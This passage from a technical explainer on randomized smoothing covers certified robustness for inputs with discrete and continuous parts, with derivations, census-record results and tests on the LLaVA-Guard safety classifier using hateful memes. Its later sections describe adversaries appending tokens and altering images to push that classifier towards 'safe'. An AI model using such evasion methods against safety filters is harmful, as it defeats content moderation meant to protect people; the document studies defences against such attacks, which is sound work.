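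Attackers may also measure their changes differently from the defender. Cullen and colleagues prove that, for real-valued inputs, a certificate under one distance can leave out attacks that are small under another. For text, a single insertion is enough to escape a Hamming certificate. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing where not to search, and recommend sharing certificates only with trusted users. Secrecy would offer limited protection, since anyone who can query the base classifier and knows the noise can estimate p and calculate the radius. Knowing the radius also doesn't help an attacker succeed inside the certified region, because the guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows everything about the system.

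To the objection that partial protection is better than none, the position paper replies that the word "guarantee" may lead organisations to neglect other defences, but it gives no example of one that has. To the objection that certificates are currently for specialists, who understand their limits, it replies that non-specialists will eventually rely on them and need clear explanations. Both replies are about how people describe and use certificates, and neither shows that smoothing makes a classifier less secure.

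Some evidence suggests that smoothing helps beyond the certified radius. In the malware tests, the smoothed network had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six attacks, and for one attack with no previously known defence, the rate fell by 20 percentage points. On text, random deletion withstood attacks better than masking in 38 of 50 comparisons, although results were mixed for attacks that insert or delete words. But these results cover only known attacks. For the language-model detectors, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* recommends certificates alongside adversarial testing, monitoring, access controls and human oversight.

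## What if an input has both discrete and continuous parts?

A census record contains categories, such as occupation and marital status, and numbers, such as age and working hours. An internet meme combines a picture with a caption. An adversary can change both parts of such an input, so the budget allows at most r changed discrete features and an ℓ2 change of at most s in the continuous features. The noise combines uniform replacement of the discrete features with Gaussian noise on the continuous ones, and p is now the label probability on copies with both kinds of noise.

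### Why separate certificates don't combine

Separate certificates for the picture and the caption each assume that the other part stays fixed. Delattre and colleagues point out that neither certificate covers an adversary who changes both.

Suppose a record consists of one bit and one number, with β = 0.2 and p = 0.95. Flipping the bit lowers the label probability to 0.80 at worst, and moving the number by σ lowers it to 0.74 at worst. Both are above one half, so neither alone is enough to change the label. If the adversary makes both changes, the probability can fall to 0.498, and the label can change. The combined loss can therefore exceed the sum of the separate losses, which would leave 0.59.

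The likelihood ratio of a noisy copy is the product of the ratios for its two parts, as it is when a graph's links and attributes get separate noise. The bit contributes a factor of 4 if it matches the clean record and 1/4 if it matches the perturbed one. The number's factor gets smaller the further the noise moves it towards its perturbed value. The worst classifier ranks copies by the product, so how far the number can move before the classifier's output changes depends on the bit.

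| Noisy bit matches | Accepts if the number has moved less than | Clean mass accepted | Perturbed mass accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean record | 3.45σ | 0.800 | 0.199 |
| The perturbed record | 0.68σ | 0.150 | 0.299 |
| Total | | 0.950 | 0.498 |

A rule with separate thresholds for the bit and the number would have to use the same cutoff in both rows. The only such rule with a clean mass of 0.95 accepts every copy whose number has moved less than 1.645σ, regardless of its bit. The label probability under this rule is 0.74 at the perturbed record, so the rule is far from the worst classifier.

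Delattre and colleagues prove the general point with a similar counterexample. Their discrete part has two outcomes, a and b, with likelihood ratios of 1 and 1/M, where M is large. The continuous part is a single number z with σ = 1. If the adversary moves z from 0 to s, the logarithm of the joint ratio is

$$\ln \eta = \ln \eta_{\text{discrete}} + \frac{s^2}{2} - s z.$$

If the worst classifier accepts outcome a up to z = c, it accepts outcome b only up to z = c − (ln M)/s. Separate thresholds on the discrete part and on z can't give this region. Two outcomes can't have ratios of exactly 1 and 1/M, as this example assumes, because the clean and perturbed probabilities each add up to one. If b is more likely under the perturbed input, a must be less likely. The flipped bit, with ratios of 4 and 1/4, meets this condition, and its two cutoffs are (ln 16)σ = 2.77σ apart.

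Applying the two certificates one after the other is valid but gives a weaker bound. After the bit flips, the label probability is at least 0.80. Using 0.80 as the new p in the Gaussian formula gives a bound of 0.44 after the number also moves by σ. This method certifies a flipped bit together with a movement of up to 0.84σ, whereas the joint calculation certifies up to 0.99σ.

Two Gaussian parts are easier to combine. If the adversary moves parts with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ by s₁ and s₂, the usual formula holds with $\sqrt{s_1^2/\sigma_1^2 + s_2^2/\sigma_2^2}$ in place of s/σ. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses the same kind of sum to certify models that process an input in several noisy steps.

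### The joint bound

Take one particular discrete change, and let its constant-ratio regions have clean masses $\mu_i$, perturbed masses $\tilde\mu_i$ and likelihood ratios $\eta_i$. Delattre and colleagues' theorem gives the lowest label probability after this change and a continuous change of length s. In the notation used here, first find the number c for which

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\Phi\!\left(c + \frac{\sigma}{s}\ln\eta_i\right) = p,$$

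and then calculate

$$\rho(p) = \sum_i \tilde\mu_i\,\Phi\!\left(c + \frac{\sigma}{s}\ln\eta_i - \frac{s}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first sum is the clean mass that the worst classifier accepts, and the second is the perturbed mass of the same copies. Each region has its own half-space, whose boundary depends on the region's likelihood ratio. In the example, c is 2.06, and the two cutoffs in the table are c ± ln 4, where ln 4 = 1.39.

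With discrete noise alone, the worst classifier usually has to split a region of tied copies. Gaussian noise breaks these ties because, within a region, the joint ratio takes any given value only on a flat boundary, which has probability zero. The first sum therefore rises continuously from 0 to 1 as c increases, so exactly one value of c gives p, and the worst classifier needs no random answers.

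As s/σ shrinks to zero, the certificate reduces to the discrete one. If the bit flips and the number hardly moves, the worst classifier accepts nearly every copy that matches the clean record and about three quarters of those that match the perturbed one. The number determines which three quarters it accepts. The bound approaches 0.80, the value for the flipped bit alone. Delattre and colleagues take this limit by letting σ grow while s stays fixed. If the adversary changes only the continuous part, every $\eta_i$ is 1, the first equation becomes Φ(c) = p, and the second gives the ordinary Gaussian bound.

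With masking, the sums reduce to a single term. The worst classifier accepts every clean copy that shows a changed feature, so only the copies that hide all r of them remain:

$$\rho(p) = \beta^r\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p-1+\beta^r}{\beta^r}\right) - \frac{s}{\sigma}\right),$$

provided p is above $1-\beta^r$. With β = 0.8, σ = 0.5, p = 0.95 and a threshold of one half, the certified distance is 0.82 with no discrete changes, 0.61 with one and 0.32 with two. With three, nothing is certified.

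The formula has the same form as the one for hierarchical smoothing, which Scholten and colleagues also combined with Gaussian noise. Their two budgets apply to the same features. The adversary may change only a few pixels of an image, and only by a limited total ℓ2 distance.

### Computing the certificate

The procedure adds a search over discrete changes to the usual sampling:

1. Calculate a lower bound on p from copies with both kinds of noise.
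2. List the discrete changes within the budget.
3. For each change, calculate the region masses and ratios, and find c by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains the answer.
4. Calculate the bound for each change and keep the lowest.
5. Certify the budget if this lowest bound exceeds τ.

The bound never rises as the continuous distance s grows, so s can be set to its limit without a search. The proof uses the perturbed-to-clean likelihood ratio, whose average over clean copies is always 1. As s grows, these ratios spread more widely around 1. The worst-case classifier accepts the share p of clean copies with the lowest ratios, so the share of perturbed copies it accepts falls as the ratios spread.

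Step 2 is short for text under uniform replacement or masking, because all changes to the same number of tokens give the same bound. For a table, the bound can also depend on which fields change. If one field has two possible values and another has forty, the same replacement rate gives them different likelihood ratios, and the minimum must cover both.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 inside a second bisection over s finds the largest certified distance. Rounding c down is safe because it lowers the calculated bound, and for the same reason one reports the lower end of the final interval for s. An appendix to the paper reverses the test in step 5, requiring the bound to stay below a limit, so the theorem is the version to implement.

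### Census records

Delattre and colleagues first tried the method on Adult, a collection of US census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. They used a linear model as the base classifier and rescaled the numerical features to a common spread. They certified more than 30% of the test records at a distance of 1.9 with no changed categories, but none beyond 0.75 with two changed categories. The results for one changed category lie between these.

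Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, had already certified both parts of such records for one kind of model, an ensemble of decision stumps. Each stump tests a single feature and returns a score, and the ensemble averages the scores. Noise on one number does not affect the stumps that test another, so they could calculate the exact distribution of the average without sampling. For the categories, they used no noise and calculated how much changing each one could shift the average towards the wrong label, then added up the r largest shifts.

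The table shows their certified accuracy on Adult in percent, giving the two income groups equal weight.

| Changed categories | Distance 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 34.3 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 51.4 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 36.7 | 24.1 | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| Model ignores categories | 74.9 | 42.4 | 14.5 | 5.1 |

At distance 1, a model that used the categories did better than one that ignored them, even after an adversary changed two of the eight. With two changes, the stumps could also be certified at distances where the linear model could not. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and accuracy measures. Unlike the method for stumps, the joint bound works for any base classifier.

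Network traffic is another mixed input, because an attacker can pad or delay packets and insert dummy ones. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies traffic classifiers against combinations of these changes, using noise designed to imitate those changes.

### Pictures with captions

Earlier certificates for models that take both images and text as input mostly relied on adding noise to the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* lists finding a suitable noise for text prompts as an open problem. Delattre and colleagues used uniform replacement for the text and tested the joint certificate for image and text on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels an image and its text as safe or unsafe.

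They wanted examples in which only the combination of image and text is harmful. From a public collection of hateful memes, they removed every meme whose text LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe by itself. They then erased the captions from the remaining images with an image editor and kept the images that the model classified as safe alone. Finally, they kept the image-text pairs that it classified as unsafe together. This left 400 examples, but the main comparison used only 100 of them, chosen because either the text-only or the joint method could certify them.

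The adversary could append tokens to the text and alter the picture. The noise replaced appended tokens with probability 0.25 and left the original text unchanged. A denoising model cleaned each noisy picture before classification. Each example required 10,000 noisy copies, and the confidence level was 99%. The decision threshold was again τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

| Certificate | Mean image radius | Mean number of appended tokens |
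|---|---|---|
| Images only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint image radius holds against an adversary who also appends one token. Both joint figures are only about 6% lower than the separate ones, so covering combined attacks weakens the certificates only slightly here. However, the selection makes the averages higher than they would be on all 400 examples. If the other 300 had no certified text budget, as the selection rule implies, the joint mean over all 400 would be about 0.8 tokens. Yet in a separate test of noise levels, the method certified 71% of examples at the same replacement rate, so it is unclear how many memes it can certify in general.

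The image radii are also large mostly because the threshold is low. For images alone, the certified radius is $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau))$, and the second term contributes 3.91σ for any p. With 10,000 copies, σ = 0.5 can't give a radius above 3.61, so the mean of 3.99 must come from heavier noise, probably the paper's other setting, σ = 1. At σ = 1, an image reaches a radius of 3.99 with a label probability of only 0.53, and its radius would be 0.08 if the threshold were one half.

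Certified accuracy fell quickly as the number of appended tokens grew. With three tokens and an image distance of 0.5, it was 38% for σ = 0.5 and 36% for σ = 1. With five or more tokens, it was close to zero at every distance.

The certificates are much weaker if the adversary may change any token of the text. The mean certified number of changes was 0.33 for the joint method and 1.02 for text alone. Since the number of changes is a whole number, a mean of 0.33 implies that at least two thirds of the examples had no certificate against even one change. One reason is that the noise has to cover the whole text. At a replacement rate of 0.25 and σ = 1, this cut the smoothed classifier's accuracy to 33%, compared with 91% when the noise covered only appended tokens. Another reason is that changing one word can change the meaning. In one meme, the caption "Look how many people love you" is harmful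 only with its picture, and replacing "love" with "hate" can change the model's classification.

The appended-token test was also run on MM-SafetyBench, a broader collection of 1,680 examples. Only 7.5% were harmful only when text and image were combined, and for these the mean certified budgets were 3.62 tokens and an image distance of 3.37. The method therefore works beyond the original memes, but few examples in a general safety test need it.

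On an H100 graphics card, the joint certificate took about 500 seconds per example, compared with 156 seconds for images alone. Running LLaVA-Guard took nearly all of this time, because the default method certifies several text budgets in turn. Computing the bound took less than a second. A faster version took 44 seconds, but it lowered the mean image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the mean text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

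An attack on 20 examples, designed to push the smoothed classifier towards "safe", broke no certificates. The reported "safe" score was 74% at the certified limits and 90% with four extra tokens, but the verdict changes only above 99.995%. Either the certificates are very conservative or the attack was weak.

### Keeping a random part of each input

A different approach hides most of both parts instead of adding noise to them. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, keep $k_1$ of the $n_1$ elements in the first part and $k_2$ of the $n_2$ in the second, where an element may be a pixel, a video frame or a short piece of sound. If the adversary changes $r_1$ and $r_2$ elements, a copy shows none of them with probability

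$$1-\Delta = \frac{\binom{n_1-r_1}{k_1}}{\binom{n_1}{k_1}}\cdot\frac{\binom{n_2-r_2}{k_2}}{\binom{n_2}{k_2}}.$$

As with masked images, no label probability can change by more than Δ. The certificate limits the number of altered elements but allows any change to each one. It therefore doesn't cover a faint change to every pixel, although that change may be well within the ℓ2 limit of a Gaussian certificate.

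Choosing $k_1$ and $k_2$ separately helps when the parts differ in size. Wang and colleagues tested a model that recognises emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, keeping 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. They certified more than 40% of test clips against changes to eight frames of each kind. Ordinary masking, which kept 3,000 frames from the combined list, certified none.

Wang and colleagues drew only 100 copies per clip, which exaggerates this difference. Certification required the leading label to be ahead of the runner-up by 2Δ, which was 0.78 for the new method and 0.92 for ordinary masking. Even a unanimous vote among 100 copies can't establish a lead of 0.87 at their confidence level, so ordinary masking was certain to score zero, however accurate the model was. The same limit explains why the new method fell to zero at ten changed frames of each kind. A few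 hundred copies would have removed the limit in both cases.

Delattre and colleagues tried this kind of subsampling on 100 of their memes and reported that it certified none. When they kept half of the text tokens and half of the image patches, the average probability of an "unsafe" verdict fell from 1 to 0.12. They counted no examples above the certification threshold, but that threshold can't have been 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, since the average would then have been no higher than that. The averages still suggest that subsampling works badly here. Certifying one changed token requires a label probability above the share of tokens kept, and at each of the four shares tested, from 5% to 50%, the average probability was less than half of that share.

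Subsampling suits emotion recognition because a facial expression is visible in many frames, so a few are usually enough. But a meme's meaning can depend on one word and one object in the picture, and a subsampled copy that hides either looks harmless. Delattre and colleagues certified no memes, even when they kept the whole picture and a fifth of the text, or the whole text and a fifth of the picture.
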